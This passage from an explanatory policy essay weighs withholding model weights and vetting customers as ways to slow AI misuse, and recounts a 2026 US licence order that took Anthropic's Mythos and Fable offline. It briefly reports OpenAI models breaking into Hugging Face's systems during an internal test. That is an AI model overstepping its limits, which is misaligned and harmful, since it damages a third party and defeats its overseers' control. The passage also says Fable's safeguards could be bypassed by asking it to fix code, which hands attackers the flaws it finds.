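A developer can also gain time by withholding weights, which doesn't restrict anyone's access to compute. Toner approves of the usual practice of keeping the best new models private for months before anyone releases an open equivalent. Even Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 could have helped a little. In the patching example, two more weeks would reduce the share of unpatched company servers from 35% to 30%. But withholding only works before release, and only if every developer with a comparable model does it. It can also set a developer back. Amodei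 believes Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos.

Developers can instead offer a closed model only to customers they have checked. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on access to some capabilities to become increasingly necessary. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the US Senate that in September 2025 the company barred companies majority-owned by entities in China and other restricted regions, wherever they are located. Anthropic also initially limited Mythos mostly to approved American institutions. Such checks affect far fewer people than a chip restriction, and the developer can give defenders access first.

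The American government applied a much blunter limit in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. Fable returned internationally on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with stricter safeguards.

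The order covered only two models, but for a time it affected more people than a targeted limit should. It also took a useful tool away from defenders. The government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards that, according to thezvi's *AI #173*, amounted to asking the model to fix a piece of code. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can use the same information. The order did not delay other developers, and anyone who lost access could still download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2.

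Limits on customers also do not cover what developers do with their own models, as Lawfare points out. OpenAI's models were running in an internal test when they broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Cutting off allies can also weaken later restrictions. After the shutdown, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny others GPS. With AI, allies have a cheaper alternative in open-weight models.
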